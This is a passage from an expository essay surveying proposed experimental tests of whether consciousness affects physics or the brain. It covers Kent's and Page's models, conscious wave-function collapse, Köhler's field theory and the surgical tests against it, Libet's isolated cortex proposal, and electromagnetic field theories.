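*Toy Models of Top Down Causation* (Kent, 2020) bases its simplest model on a cellular automaton simpler than the Game of Life. The automaton has a single row of cells, each on or off, and every step produces a new row. Under rule 110 in Stephen Wolfram's catalogue of 256 such rules, a cell is on at the next step if it or its right-hand neighbour is on now, unless the cell and both its neighbours are all on. The rule produces a background pattern called the "ether", which repeats every 14 cells. Small irregularities called gliders travel through the ether at a steady speed. When two gliders meet, they usually produce a few new ones, much as particles do in a collider.

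Kent then adds a probability *p* that, at one particular step, a single cell somewhere in a limited stretch of the row takes the wrong value. If the cell is far from any glider, the error usually causes a few ripples that die out, but an error close to a glider can change or destroy it. So far, the gliders are only weakly emergent.

The strongly emergent part is a further law about gliders. It gives each possible final outcome a weight, which is 1 if the original gliders survive and 0 if they do not, and changes the probabilities accordingly:

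new probability = C × weight × ordinary probability

C is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Rule 110 stays the same, so the law changes only the probabilities of the errors.

As an invented example, suppose that *p* is 0.1, that the error is equally likely to fall on any of 21 cells, and that an error in 4 of those cells would damage a glider. Each cell then has a chance of 0.1/21, or about 0.48%, of having the error. The 4 dangerous cells together have a chance of 1.90%, and the 17 harmless ones 8.10%. The law makes the dangerous errors impossible, which leaves 90% + 8.10% = 98.10% of the original probability. Dividing the remaining probabilities by 0.981 brings the total back to 100%.

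| Outcome | Ordinary probability | Probability under the glider law |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 90.00% | 90.00 / 0.981 = 91.75% |
| Error in a harmless cell | 8.10% | 8.10 / 0.981 = 8.25% |
| Error in a dangerous cell | 1.90% | 0 |

The error rate therefore falls from 10% to about 8.25%. Over *n* runs, the standard error of a 10% rate is √(0.1 × 0.9/*n*), or 0.3/√*n*, so an observer who only counted errors would need about 2,650 runs for the gap of 1.75 percentage points to equal three standard errors. Even then, chance would make the observed gap smaller than three standard errors about half the time. For a nine in ten chance of seeing a gap that large, the observer would need about 5,100 runs.

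Looking at where the errors fall is much quicker. By ordinary chance, about 50 of the 2,650 runs would contain a dangerous error, whereas the glider law allows none. If 240 runs passed without one, the ordinary probabilities would already be hard to believe, since they give that result only a 1% chance. A single confirmed dangerous error would refute the law. Someone who knows which events a psychophysical law suppresses may need only a tenth as many observations as someone looking for a general disturbance.

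The effect can be far larger than in this illustration. Kent takes two gliders on course to meet and shows the result of an error in each of the 21 cells between them, one at a time. Only 6 of the 21 errors leave the final gliders unchanged. With *p* still at 0.1, the law would cut the error rate from 10% to about 3.1%, and about 170 runs would be enough for a gap of three standard errors.

In a variant, the law gives a weight of 1 to a different chosen result of a collision and 0 to everything else. Three of the 21 errors turn the pair into the same single glider. At *p* = 0.1 this would happen by chance in one collision out of 70, but under the variant it happens every time. Studying only cells far from any glider would not reveal this. The law resembles the extra term that Carroll and Parola described, which is zero until the parts form the right kind of whole.

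The law appears to make the present depend on the future, since the chance of an error now depends on which gliders emerge later. Kent replies that earlier rows determine which gliders are present when the error occurs. Some unknown carrier could bring information about those gliders to each cell, no faster than light, and set the cell's chance of an error in advance. This makes the model compatible with relativity, but only by adding a carrier that nobody has described.

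Kent uses the gliders to represent physical structures that carry an element of consciousness, such as an experience of blue. In the basic version, such experiences persist despite noise in their parts, and in the variant they follow their own laws, which override the probabilities for their parts. He does not claim that brains work like this. The model does not specify which structures in a brain correspond to gliders, how large *p* is or what any neuron will do. The equations do not require gliders to feel anything, because the weights depend only on the pattern of cells. Kent shows that a law about wholes can bias chance events in the parts without contradicting itself or the rule that the parts follow.

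### Changing quantum probabilities

Kent had already applied a similar idea to quantum theory in *Quanta and Qualia*. There, Kent imagines that nature divides space into small cubes, larger than a small molecule and perhaps not much larger than a neuron. If the matter in a cube and its neighbours meets a certain mathematical condition, that cube has a felt quality of a certain kind. Quantum theory then gives a probability P_q(D) for each possible distribution D of felt qualities over space and time. Kent supposes that the true probability is slightly different:

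P_true(D) = C × P_q(D) × A(D)

A(D) is a weight that depends only on the felt qualities, and C again makes the total 1. If A is slightly larger for distributions with more felt qualities, evolution would tend to favour creatures with more of them. Kent finds the idea attractive for this reason, given James's argument.

The size of the effect depends on A, which Kent leaves open. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two outcomes are equally likely in quantum theory, and that the one with more felt qualities has a 1% larger weight. Its probability would be 1.01/2.01, or 50.25%, and an experimenter would need about 360,000 trials for the gap from 50% to reach three standard errors. If the weight were only 0.01% larger, the experimenter would need about 10,000 times as many trials. Each experiment could limit how far A departs from 1, but none could exclude every possible A.

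A more serious difficulty is that D includes all felt qualities everywhere, past and future. The probability that a person does something today would depend partly on how much experience the person's descendants and any creatures they affect will have. Nobody could calculate that from the present state of a brain. Kent calls the model a cartoon and says he doesn't mean any of its details seriously, but he does take the general idea seriously. He put the chance that something specific to consciousness causes deviations from quantum theory at perhaps 15%, and the chance that experimenters would be able to detect such deviations within fifty years at perhaps 3%.

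### Signals that cross the brain faster than light

Don Page starts from an objection to locality, the principle Carroll relied on. *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (Page, 2020) assigns each possible experience an "awareness operator", a mathematical object that picks out a feature of the quantum state. The operator's average value in that state determines how much of the experience there is. In the simplest form of the theory, the operators only determine the experiences and have no effect on matter, so consciousness is epiphenomenal.

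Page then asks what would happen if the operators also contributed to the Hamiltonian, which determines how a quantum state changes. An alert person's experience contains many bits of information. Only a few kinds of field, including those of electrons, quarks and light, are noticeably active in a human body, and simple combinations of their values at single points would not yield enough different operators for this. The operators therefore probably depend on many places at once. If so, a disturbance on one side of a conscious region could affect the other side immediately, before light could cross it.

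How much time a signal would save depends on the size of the region. For a lower limit, Page supposes that an experience needs at least as much matter as several hundred water molecules, and uses a cube with ten molecules along each edge. Light crosses that cube, which is about 3 nanometres wide, in 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds). For an upper limit, he uses the size of the back half of the cortex, about 10 centimetres, which light crosses in about 300 picoseconds (3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds). Even the upper figure is about three million times shorter than a nerve impulse, so ordinary recordings of neurons would not reveal a time saving this small.

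The energy involved is much less certain. Page estimates it from the size of the region in three ways, depending on whether the operators act mainly on protons, electrons or the electromagnetic field.

| What the operators act on | Region of 10 centimetres | Region of 3 nanometres |
|---|---|---|
| Protons or neutrons | 10⁻²⁰ electronvolts | 10⁻⁵ electronvolts |
| Electrons | 10⁻¹⁷ electronvolts | 10⁻² electronvolts |
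| Electromagnetic field | 2 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts | 10³ electronvolts |

These estimates span 23 powers of ten, and Page stresses that the true figure could be even smaller, or zero. Nearly all of them are below the typical energy of random thermal motion at body temperature, which is about 0.03 electronvolts. An effect this weak could exist without noticeably changing what a neuron does.

Page sees three obstacles to a test. Physicists would have to experiment inside the conscious parts of living brains without causing serious pain or damage, and they would have to measure extremely short times. At such low energies, quantum fluctuations would also obscure the time saved unless physicists collected a great deal of data. X-rays could in principle cross the brain at nearly the speed of light, but each photon carries so much energy that the effect on it would probably be negligible. Page therefore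 thinks a definitive test is unlikely in the foreseeable future. He also thinks the effect is improbable, because a theory in which the operators do not affect matter is simpler. He considers the question worth pursuing only because a positive answer would be so surprising.

### Consciousness and the collapse of the wave function

The best-developed proposal concerns a gap in quantum theory. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as a particle being in one place and being in another. While undisturbed, it changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation and stays in a superposition. When someone measures it, only one result appears, and the Born rule gives its probability. The standard theory describes this as a sudden "collapse" of the wave function (the mathematical description of the state), but does not define what counts as a measurement.

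In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures a particle in a sealed laboratory. If the Schrödinger equation applied to everything in the laboratory, the friend would end up in a superposition of seeing one result and seeing the other. Wigner found this absurd and suggested that consciousness collapses the superposition to a single result. Chalmers and McQueen (2021), in *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function*, turn this suggestion into a mathematical model. They do not endorse it and have considerable sympathy for rival interpretations of quantum theory, but they think it deserves investigation. In their model, experiences resist superposition, so when a brain begins to enter a superposition of two experiences, it collapses to one of them, and whatever the person is looking at collapses too.

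The simplest version, in which experiences can never be in a superposition, fails because of the quantum Zeno effect. A system can change from one definite state to another only by passing through superpositions of the two, and each measurement tends to send it back to where it started. Suppose that a system would go from state 1 to state 2 in one second if undisturbed. With ten evenly spaced measurements, the chance that all of them find it in state 1 is about 78%. With a hundred, it is about 98%, and with continuous measurement the system never changes. A law that constantly forbade superpositions of experience would have the same effect as continuous measurement, so an unconscious person would never wake up, and consciousness could never have appeared in the universe.

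Chalmers and McQueen avoid this by making the collapse gradual. They borrow an equation that the physicist Philip Pearle and others developed for collapses that have nothing to do with consciousness:

dψ = [−iH dt + √λ (A − ⟨A⟩) dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

Here ψ is the state of the system and H is the Hamiltonian. The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger equation. A is the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨A⟩ is its average in the current state, dW is a small random fluctuation, and λ sets the speed of collapse. Pearle compared the process to two gamblers with $60 and $40 who bet a dollar at a time on a fair coin until one has everything. The richer gambler wins 60% of the time. Likewise, a state that starts with a probability of 60% is the outcome of 60% of collapses, as the Born rule requires. The speed is proportional to the square of the difference in A between the two states,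 so doubling the difference makes the superposition decay four times as fast. Superpositions of states that differ little in A can therefore last long enough for change to happen.

Under this solution, people would often be in small superpositions of experiences, and it is hard to say what that would be like. Chalmers and McQueen consider this a significant drawback of the model.

The equation also needs a physical quantity A that tracks experience. *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse* (2014), by Kremnizer and Ranchin, makes the rate of collapse depend on a quantum version of integrated information. Okon and Sebastián's *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model* (2018) uses an operator that measures consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen object that tracking only the amount of consciousness is not enough, because a person looking at a screen in a superposition of blue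 and green might be equally conscious whether they saw blue or green, so nothing would collapse. They instead use integrated information theory's "Q-shape", which mathematically describes both what an experience is like and how much of it there is.

Kent (2020), in *Collapse and Measures of Consciousness*, replies that a real brain would almost never be exactly equally conscious of blue and green, since the two colours excite different cells and call up different memories. Even a tiny difference might cause a fast collapse, depending on the value of λ, which nobody has calculated or measured. Kent compares this with theories in which gravity causes collapse. Physicists had a definite estimate of the rate for those theories, and an experiment appears to have excluded the most natural version. Without such an estimate, a theory of conscious collapse is difficult to refute.

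### What collapse would change

Unlike Kent's reweighting, this model keeps the Born rule, so collapse would produce one of the possible events in the brain with the probabilities that quantum theory already gives. Warm surroundings also destroy almost all interference between different brain states, whether or not anything collapses. Interference is the wave-like effect by which the parts of a superposition reinforce or cancel each other. Comparing a neuron's firing in waking and in sleep would therefore not test the model, because the firing should follow ordinary predictions in both.

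Chalmers and McQueen accept much of this. In a "quantum zombie" world, the physical states that accompany experiences in our world would cause the collapses without any experience, and people would behave as they do here. Chalmers and McQueen accept that no experiment could tell whether consciousness or the matching brain state causes collapse in our world. They prefer to attribute it to consciousness because a basic law would then involve a basic property, and because most people think consciousness has effects. Those reasons will not persuade a physicalist, who can treat the collapse law as one about brain states. Chalmers and McQueen also mention a version in which experiences of choosing bias the probabilities towards intelligent actions, but do not find it attractive.

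The model does predict something new for systems that experimenters can isolate from their surroundings. If a conscious system is in a superposition of different experiences, interference should disappear. Experimenters have already seen interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms, which counts against any theory in which something that simple is conscious and collapses quickly. An experiment on a whole isolated person would be the most direct test, but Chalmers and McQueen call it far-fetched. A detailed simulation of a brain on a quantum computer might be more feasible. If the simulation showed interference, the brain's computational organisation would not be enough to cause collapse, though some biological feature still might.

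### Tests on quantum computers

Integrated information theory allows a much easier test because it implies that some very small systems are slightly conscious. Chalmers and McQueen's example is a dyad, a pair of units that swap their states at every step. If a quantum computer held a dyad in a superposition of two states with different Q-shapes and the interference remained, fast collapse and the usual form of the theory could not both be right. A quantum gate built in 2016 comes close but does not seem to qualify, because its parts do not feed back into each other. Chalmers and McQueen expect such experiments to show interference. A supporter could then say that very small systems are not conscious after all, or that collapse is slow.

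In *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023, revised March 2026), McQueen, Durham and Müller propose building the dyad from two photons in crossed optical cables. They also show that the test is harder than it seemed. The dyad has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11. States that differ in one unit have similar Q-shapes, while states that differ in both are further apart, like opposite corners of a square. A single quantity A places the four states along a line, where no four points can have the same distances between them as the corners of a square. Some superpositions would therefore collapse faster than they should, given the difference between the experiences.

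Adding more quantities can solve the problem, but a general law would need a great many. McQueen and colleagues calculate that a system of *n* elements with *d* states each needs up to (2ⁿ − 1)(2dⁿ + 1) quantities, which is 27 for a dyad and 385 for three elements with three states each. The quantum version needs 99 for a dyad. In the latest form of integrated information theory, all four states of the dyad have the same experience, so a superposition of them would not test the model. A larger system might, but its predicted collapse rates would be very hard to calculate, and an experimenter without them could not easily tell collapse from ordinary disturbances to the equipment. McQueen and colleagues do not think this rules the model out, but it removes much of the model's appeal as a theory that a small quantum computer could soon settle.

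The newest results use a version of Wigner's friend. In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (Laux and Cavalcanti, 2026), Charlie, who is inside Alice's laboratory, measures one of two entangled particles, and Bob measures the other elsewhere. Alice then either asks Charlie for his result or reverses his measurement and measures the particle herself. Suppose that whatever an observer sees is a single fact for everyone, and that a free choice is correlated only with events that light could reach from it afterwards. These two assumptions limit how closely Alice's results can match Bob's, so that a certain combination of the results, S, cannot be greater than 0. Quantum theory allows S to reach 2√2 − 2, or about 0.83, but only if Alice can undo Charlie's measurement. If Charlie's experience had collapsed the state, she could not undo it, and S would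 stay at or below 0.

Small programs on an IBM quantum computer acted as Charlie. One recorded a result and used it to switch something on, another used a first result to guess a second, and a third used it to decide how much to bet. S was greater than 0 for all of them. This is evidence against the idea that collapse happens quickly whenever a system records information and acts on it. The result is weak evidence about brains, since few people would expect such programs to have experiences. Laux and Cavalcanti think that a conclusive test would need a human-level artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer, which is far beyond present quantum hardware. In the meantime, they recommend testing increasingly sophisticated observers in case new physics appears.

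Other experiments have made Pearle's original kind of collapse, which is triggered by mass rather than consciousness, less plausible. According to Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the remaining range of possible parameter values is so small that it would seem a little conspiratorial for the true values to lie within it. These limits do not apply directly to collapse caused by consciousness, which would not affect unconscious matter. Kent still expects experiments to reveal some deeper physics beneath quantum theory.

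Kent has also suggested tests with human observers. Physicists have repeatedly found correlations between distant particles that, on the usual assumptions, no influence limited to the speed of light could explain. But if collapse needs a conscious observer and its effects spread no faster than light, those experiments have a loophole, because light could pass between the two ends before anyone at either end became aware of a result. If awareness takes a tenth of a second, closing the loophole would require two observers about 30,000 kilometres apart, more than twice the diameter of the Earth. Kent does not predict an unusual result, but thinks even a small chance of one justifies doing the experiment.

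### How the models compare

| Model | What it predicts | How large the effect is | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider law | Errors that would destroy a conscious structure never happen | In the illustration, the error rate falls from 10% to 8.25% | One confirmed error of that kind |
| Reweighted quantum probabilities | Outcomes with more felt qualities are slightly more likely | Unspecified | No single experiment, though each can limit the weights |
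| Awareness operators that affect matter | Signals cross conscious tissue faster than light | 10 attoseconds to 300 picoseconds saved; 10⁻²⁰ to 10³ electronvolts | Precise timing that shows no early signals, if the energy is large enough to detect |
| Fast collapse | Isolated conscious systems show no interference between different experiences | Almost complete loss of interference | Lasting interference in a system that everyone agrees is conscious |
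| Slow collapse | The interference fades gradually | Depends on λ, which is unknown | Nothing, unless a theory sets a minimum λ |

The models differ most in whether a physiologist could test them. Page's effect is too brief and probably too weak to detect, and collapse that follows the Born rule would not change how neurons fire. Models that alter the probabilities could have an effect detectable at a single synapse, which may or may not release its chemical signal when an impulse arrives. If the chance of release were 30% when no relevant experience was present and 31% during pain, the difference would amount to three standard errors after about 19,000 impulses, or about half an hour at ten impulses a second. But recent activity and brain chemistry also change the chance of release, often by much more than one percentage point, so researchers would have to allow for both.

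## Experiments on electrical fields and isolated pieces of cortex

Kent's and Page's models add something to the laws of physics but do not identify where in the brain to look for it. Other theories tie experience to the electrical field that active neurons create in the tissue around them, which physiologists already measure. In the 1950s, two teams surgically disturbed such fields with metal, insulating plates or a knife.

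### Köhler's currents

The German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler helped to found Gestalt psychology, which held that people perceive organised wholes. A melody, for example, remains recognisable in a new key although every note has changed. According to Neisser (2002), in *Wolfgang Köhler*, Köhler's most basic commitment was to isomorphism, the principle that the structure of an experience mirrors the structure of the underlying brain activity. On this principle, if a person sees a circle inside a square, something in the brain must have a corresponding arrangement.

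Köhler thought that this something was electric current, spreading through the visual cortex without regard to the boundaries between cells. In his theory, as Jones (2013) describes it in *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*, dense current corresponds to a figure and a sharp change in current to its outline. Half of the visual cortex lies in each hemisphere, yet people see one undivided scene. Köhler explained this by proposing that strong currents through the fibres joining the hemispheres in effect close the gap. According to Stadler (1981), in *Feldtheorie heute*, the network of neurons merely supplied the energy.

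Köhler found indirect support in an illusion. If someone stares at a figure for about half a minute and then looks at another figure in nearly the same place, the second one can seem shifted or changed in size. Köhler and Hans Wallach studied these after-effects in the 1940s and proposed that the first figure's current raises the electrical resistance of the tissue, so the second figure's current takes a different route. In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held looked for the currents themselves, with electrodes on the back of volunteers' heads. As a bright object moved back and forth, the recorded current changed direction in step with it. Köhler later obtained similar recordings directly from the cortex of cats.

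The recordings showed that currents accompany vision, but almost any theory predicts this because active neurons generate currents. Neisser concludes that Köhler never proved that the currents had the role he proposed. To find out, someone had to disturb the currents and see whether vision changed.

### Gold, tantalum and mica

Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes published the first such test in 1951. They trained two monkeys to choose between visual patterns, then laid strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one and pushed gold pins into the visual cortex of the other. Gold conducts electricity about a hundred million times better than brain tissue, so the metal should have evened out the voltage differences that drove Köhler's currents. If the currents gave patterns their perceived shape, the monkeys should have seen the patterns distorted or not at all, but both still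 chose correctly.

Roger Sperry had earlier cut the arm area of monkeys' cortex into many upright blocks and found surprisingly little loss of coordination. In 1955 Sperry, Nancy Miner and Ronald Myers published more demanding tests of vision in cats. They trained the cats to pick out a triangle from other shapes that became more and more like it. They then made criss-cross cuts through the grey matter of the visual cortex in some cats, and inserted tantalum wires there in some to short-circuit any currents. In a companion study, Sperry and Miner inserted upright plates of mica, an insulator, to block the currents. The cats could still make fine discriminations, and their losses were modest considering the damage.

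Köhler objected that metal in contact with tissue quickly polarises, meaning that ions collect on its surface and create a voltage that opposes the current. After a moment, the gold would have conducted almost no steady current. He also thought the cats had done suspiciously well, since so much damage to the visual cortex should have impaired their vision under any theory.

Polarisation is a good objection to the gold foil experiment, because Köhler's currents were slow and steady. But it does not apply to the mica, which Sperry and Miner chose because it blocks current. The cats' success is also not so puzzling if vision depends on wiring, because the cuts and plates ran vertically and so spared many of the fibres that leave the cortex, travel through the white matter beneath and return elsewhere.

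Jones repeats a different objection, from Benjamin Libet and Susan Pockett, that electrical fields could have arched over the obstacles, and concludes that the experiments were flawed. This might save some field theories, but hardly Köhler's. In brain tissue, slow currents flow along the electrical field, so a plate that diverts the current also bends the field, over a distance of roughly the plate's width. On Köhler's theory, a triangle should then look bent. A better defence is that the cats may have adapted to a constant distortion, as people adapt to distorting spectacles, although fine discriminations would presumably have suffered at first.

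Stadler calls both experiments highly disputed, but Köhler's theory largely disappeared from the scientific literature after them. By then physiologists also had a rival explanation for some of the same phenomena. Neighbouring cells in the eye inhibit one another, which exaggerates the contrast at edges without any current spreading freely through the tissue.

Despite their flaws, these experiments were good tests. Köhler's theory was more specific than most theories of consciousness. He had named a physical quantity, located it in the visual cortex and described how its shape affected what an animal saw. The experimenters could therefore change that quantity while leaving most of the wiring alone, and they chose a task for which his theory and its rivals made different predictions.

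### Why Köhler's field was ordinary physics

The Gestalt psychologists defined a Gestalt as a whole with properties that nobody could derive from similar properties of its parts. Köhler's 1920 book argued that physics is full of such wholes. For example, the density of charge at each point on a metal object depends on the shape of the whole object, and if some charge is removed from one place, the rest redistributes everywhere on it. Although Köhler's language can sound like Broad's, both effects follow from the ordinary repulsion between charges.

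Köhler wrote in *Gestalt Psychology Today* (1959) that the Gestalt psychologists' reasoning had required "no new assumptions" in physics, and that they had only paid attention to something the existing formulas already implied. The currents were therefore at most weakly emergent. Neisser says Köhler believed that brain and mind are identical, which would make Köhler's theory a structure-fixed view. Jones classes it as "perhaps dualist", because Köhler wrote that currents determine images and not that they are images.

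The cats' success counts against the theory on either reading, whether seeing a triangle is a pattern of current or merely accompanies one by a law of nature.

### Libet's slab of cortex

The American physiologist Benjamin Libet is best known for recording brain activity that begins before people report deciding to move. Many people cite this result in support of physicalism, but Libet thought experience was not physical. In 1994 he proposed a strongly emergent "conscious mental field". The activity of many neurons would produce the field, only its owner could observe it, and it could act back on neurons. Jones explains that the field was meant to account for both the unity of experience and the influence of the will on the body.

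Libet's test requires a patient who already needs an operation to remove a piece of cortex, for instance because it causes epileptic seizures. Before removing it, the surgeon would:

1. Find a place in the piece where electrical stimulation gives the patient a sensation, such as tingling in the hand. Patients can be awake for this, since the brain itself feels no pain.
2. Cut through the nerve fibres on every side of the piece and underneath it, leaving the blood vessels on its surface intact, so that it becomes a living slab with no neural connection to the rest of the brain.
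3. Rouse the slab with drugs or mild stimulation, because isolated cortex tends to fall silent.
4. Stimulate the same place again and ask the patient what she feels.

According to ordinary neuroscience, the patient should feel nothing she can report, because no signal can travel from the slab to the areas that control speech. Libet predicted that she would report a sensation, because the slab would contribute to the mental field and the field would act on the speech areas.

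If the patient reported nothing, the result would be only moderate evidence against Libet, because the slab might be too damaged or too quiet to produce any experience. If the chance of this were 70%, the lack of a report would multiply the odds on his theory by about 0.7. It also would not show that the slab had no experience, because both the structure-fixed view and epiphenomenal strong emergence allow the slab to have an experience that nobody could report.

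A report from the patient would be far more interesting, though the surgeon would have to rule out guessing, leftover fibres and leaking current. Guessing is the easiest to rule out. If a coin toss decided whether to stimulate on each of 20 trials, a patient who felt nothing would have about one chance in a million of guessing all 20 correctly.

Leaking current is harder to exclude because a knife cut fills with blood and other fluid, which conduct electricity well. In uniform tissue, the field at a distance *r* from a small electrode is

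E = ρI / 4πr²

where *I* is the current and ρ the resistivity of the tissue, about 3 ohm-metres. A current of 2 milliamperes, which is realistic for this kind of surgery, gives a field of about 5 volts per metre one centimetre away. Fields weaker than that can affect neurons, at least when they last longer than a brief pulse. The surgeon could check by silencing the slab with a local anaesthetic and repeating the stimulation. If the patient still felt tingling, the current must have reached cells outside it.

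If a sensation survived all these checks, ordinary physics would have great difficulty explaining it, because no known influence could carry signals across the gap in the required way. Interactive strong emergence would then become much more plausible. Libet's theory is unusual in predicting an effect that a patient could describe.

It is less clear what would refute Libet's proposal. He thought that the field could cross a thin cut but not a "substantial gap", such as the one between a patient's hemispheres after surgeons have cut the fibres connecting them. Jones points out that Libet did not explain why. Without a maximum distance, or a reason for one, a supporter could always reply that the surgeon's cut had been too wide.

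Nobody seems to have tried Libet's experiment, and Closer to Truth, a public-television series and website about science and philosophy, describes it as a test that "has never been performed". Surgeons do carry out a related operation, multiple subpial transection, introduced in the 1980s for epilepsy in areas they cannot safely remove, such as those for language. They make parallel cuts about five millimetres apart, which sever the horizontal fibres that spread seizures but leave the vertical ones. Most patients keep most of the area's functions. Because the strips of cortex stay connected from below, the operation resembles Sperry's experiments on cats more than Libet's.

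### Cortex that surgeons have disconnected

Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, usually in children, produces the nearest thing to Libet's slab. The surgeon cuts the fibres that connect most or all of a diseased hemisphere to the other hemisphere and to the deeper parts of the brain, but leaves the tissue in place with its blood supply. The patient wakes up and talks, using the other hemisphere. The large area of disconnected cortex stays alive, with no sensory input and no control over behaviour. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have asked whether it might be an "island of awareness", with experiences that nobody could report.

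In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues published electrical recordings from ten children before and after the operation, in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans*. While the children were awake after surgery, the connected hemisphere showed normal waking activity. The disconnected cortex produced large slow waves, fewer than two a second, and its activity had shifted towards low frequencies. The researchers measured this shift with the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength of the activity falls as frequency rises. In the disconnected cortex, the exponent had values typical of deep dreamless sleep, deep anaesthesia and the vegetative state. The slow waves persisted for months or years after surgery.

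This is reasonable evidence that the disconnected cortex has little or no experience, since slow waves of this kind usually go with unconsciousness. But researchers learned this from whole brains, by comparing recordings with people's reports or behavior. There are also exceptions, such as children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, who have very strong slow waves while awake and responding to other people. In the surgical patients, the cortex was already diseased before the operation, so its slow waves may partly reflect injury.

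The comparison with Libet's slab is also limited because Colombo and colleagues did not stimulate the disconnected cortex and ask the children what they felt. But seizures can act as a stimulus, and they often continue in the disconnected hemisphere, where doctors can see them in recordings while the patient carries on as normal. Before such an operation, a seizure in sensory cortex can cause tingling or flashes of light, so the absence of comparable sensations afterwards is some evidence against a mental field that unites all the living cortex in one head. It is weaker evidence against Libet's own theory, because he could count a disconnection on this scale as a substantial gap. Many of the patients are also too young or too disabled to describe subtle sensations.

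Recordings like these help scientists find out which states of cortex go with experience, a question on which physicalists and strong emergentists can agree.

### Electromagnetic theories since Libet

Current field theories mostly use the ordinary electromagnetic field. Pyramidal cells, which are large neurons in the cortex, stand side by side, so when many receive signals at the same moment, their small fields add up, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the total. The brain processes colour, shape and movement in different places, and the binding problem is how it combines them into the perception of a single object. Defenders of field theories think the field solves this problem because it is continuous, whereas neurons are separate cells.

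Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, proposes that experiences are identical with certain electromagnetic patterns that the brain generates. This is a physicalist theory similar to the structure-fixed view, but it identifies experience with the field instead of the wiring. Some of the evidence comes from Walter Freeman's recordings of animals smelling odours such as banana and sawdust. Each odour produced its own spatial pattern of voltage, and the pattern changed when the animals learned to associate the odour with a reward. Jones takes this as a sign that the patterns reflect awareness of the odour and not just its chemistry. But neurons produce the field, so a change in their firing would alter the pattern whether or not the field played any part in awareness.

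The British geneticist Johnjoe McFadden gives the field a larger causal role. On his theory, neurons feed information into the field, which combines it and then influences neurons that are already close to firing. The conscious part of the field is the part that reaches the neurons controlling movement, which is how people can talk about their experiences. McFadden thinks synchronised firing so often accompanies attention and perception because synchrony strengthens the field.

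However, strength alone cannot make a field conscious. The brain's most synchronised activity occurs in deep sleep and in generalised seizures, when people usually experience nothing. McFadden can reply that such fields carry little information, but he would then need a way to distinguish the information in the field from the same information in the neurons that produce it.

Experiments that stimulate the brain from outside do not separate the effects of its electrical field from those of its neurons' signals. Magnetic pulses and weak currents through the scalp can change perception and mood, and some defenders of field theories cite this as evidence that the brain's own field matters. But Strupp (2024), who favours a field theory, points out in *A new variant of the electromagnetic field theory of consciousness* that outside stimulation may always act on neurons directly. Strupp proposes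 shielding parts of the field without disturbing the neural signals. Shielding inside the cortex would be a modern version of Sperry's mica plates, and the material would again be difficult to place without damaging cells.

Hales and Ericson (2022), in *Electromagnetism's Bridge Across the Explanatory Gap*, argue more broadly that every theory of consciousness is implicitly about electromagnetic fields, because practically everything in the brain above the scale of the atomic nucleus, including its chemistry, is electromagnetic. They are right about the physics, but the same is true of the liver, so this fact alone can't explain why brains produce experience. Kitchener and Hales (2022), in *What Neuroscientists Think, and Don't Think, About Consciousness*, describe the idea that experience arises from neural signalling alone as strong or "magical" emergence, because nothing known about the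 signals explains why it should. But both papers accept that nobody can yet explain why a field should produce experience either. Mary could learn the strength of the field at every point in a viewer's brain and be no closer to knowing how red looks.

### Weak fields and the firing of neurons

There is good evidence that the brain's own electrical field affects neurons. Physiologists call this ephaptic coupling, an electrical influence between cells that does not pass through synapses. In 2010, Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick showed that fields of about 0.5 volts per metre could alter the timing of slow waves in slices of ferret cortex. Applying a field that imitated the slice's own made the waves stronger and more regular, and reversing the direction of the applied field weakened them. In 2011, Costas Anastassiou and colleagues found that similarly weak fields made neurons in slices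 of rat cortex fire in step with the field.

These effects are small. A field of one volt per metre changes the voltage across a pyramidal cell's membrane by roughly 0.2 millivolts, while a resting cell needs a change of perhaps 15 millivolts to fire. The field therefore mainly affects the timing of cells that are already about to fire. McFadden also cites magnetic stimulation, which can make resting neurons fire, as evidence that fields of the brain's own strength affect neurons. That comparison is doubtful because a magnetic coil typically induces about 100 volts per metre in the cortex, while the brain's own fields seldom exceed a few.

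In 2019 Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues studied slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus. They cut a slice completely in two and placed the pieces back in contact. The waves crossed the cut, although no fibre connected the two sides, and they stopped crossing when the gap was about 0.4 millimetres wide. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the electrical field was probably carrying them. Libet and Ralph Gerard had seen something similar in frog brains around 1940, and Köhler had cited that work in support of his currents. An ordinary electrical field might therefore explain a report from a patient with Libet's isolated slab. A surgeon could exclude this explanation by holding the cut open by a millimetre or so.

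The electrical field of a population of neurons is only weakly emergent. At any point it is the sum of the contributions from all the nearby charges, and it acts through ordinary electrical forces, like the lattice in Ellis's semiconductors. Ephaptic coupling can still look like downward causation, because the field changes what each neuron in the population does. The field affected Fröhlich and McCormick's slices even though they presumably felt nothing.

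The coupling is another ordinary cause of error in the proposed comparison of waking and sleeping cortex, since slow waves in sleep produce stronger fields. Only a few field theories predict that an error would remain after researchers included the field in the model. In the 1990s, Karl Popper, Ingemar Lindahl and Peter Århem proposed that the mind is not physical and acts on neurons through the brain's electromagnetic field. Jones notes that Lindahl and Århem thought a tiny influence could be enough, since a chance change in a single ion channel can sometimes make a neuron fire. If they are right, the field in a conscious brain should sometimes differ from the field its charges and currents produce. Physiologists could look for such differences by measuring currents and voltages at many closely spaced points in the cortex of a waking animal and checking whether each matches the values calculated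 from the other.

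## Experiments that match felt qualities to neural activity

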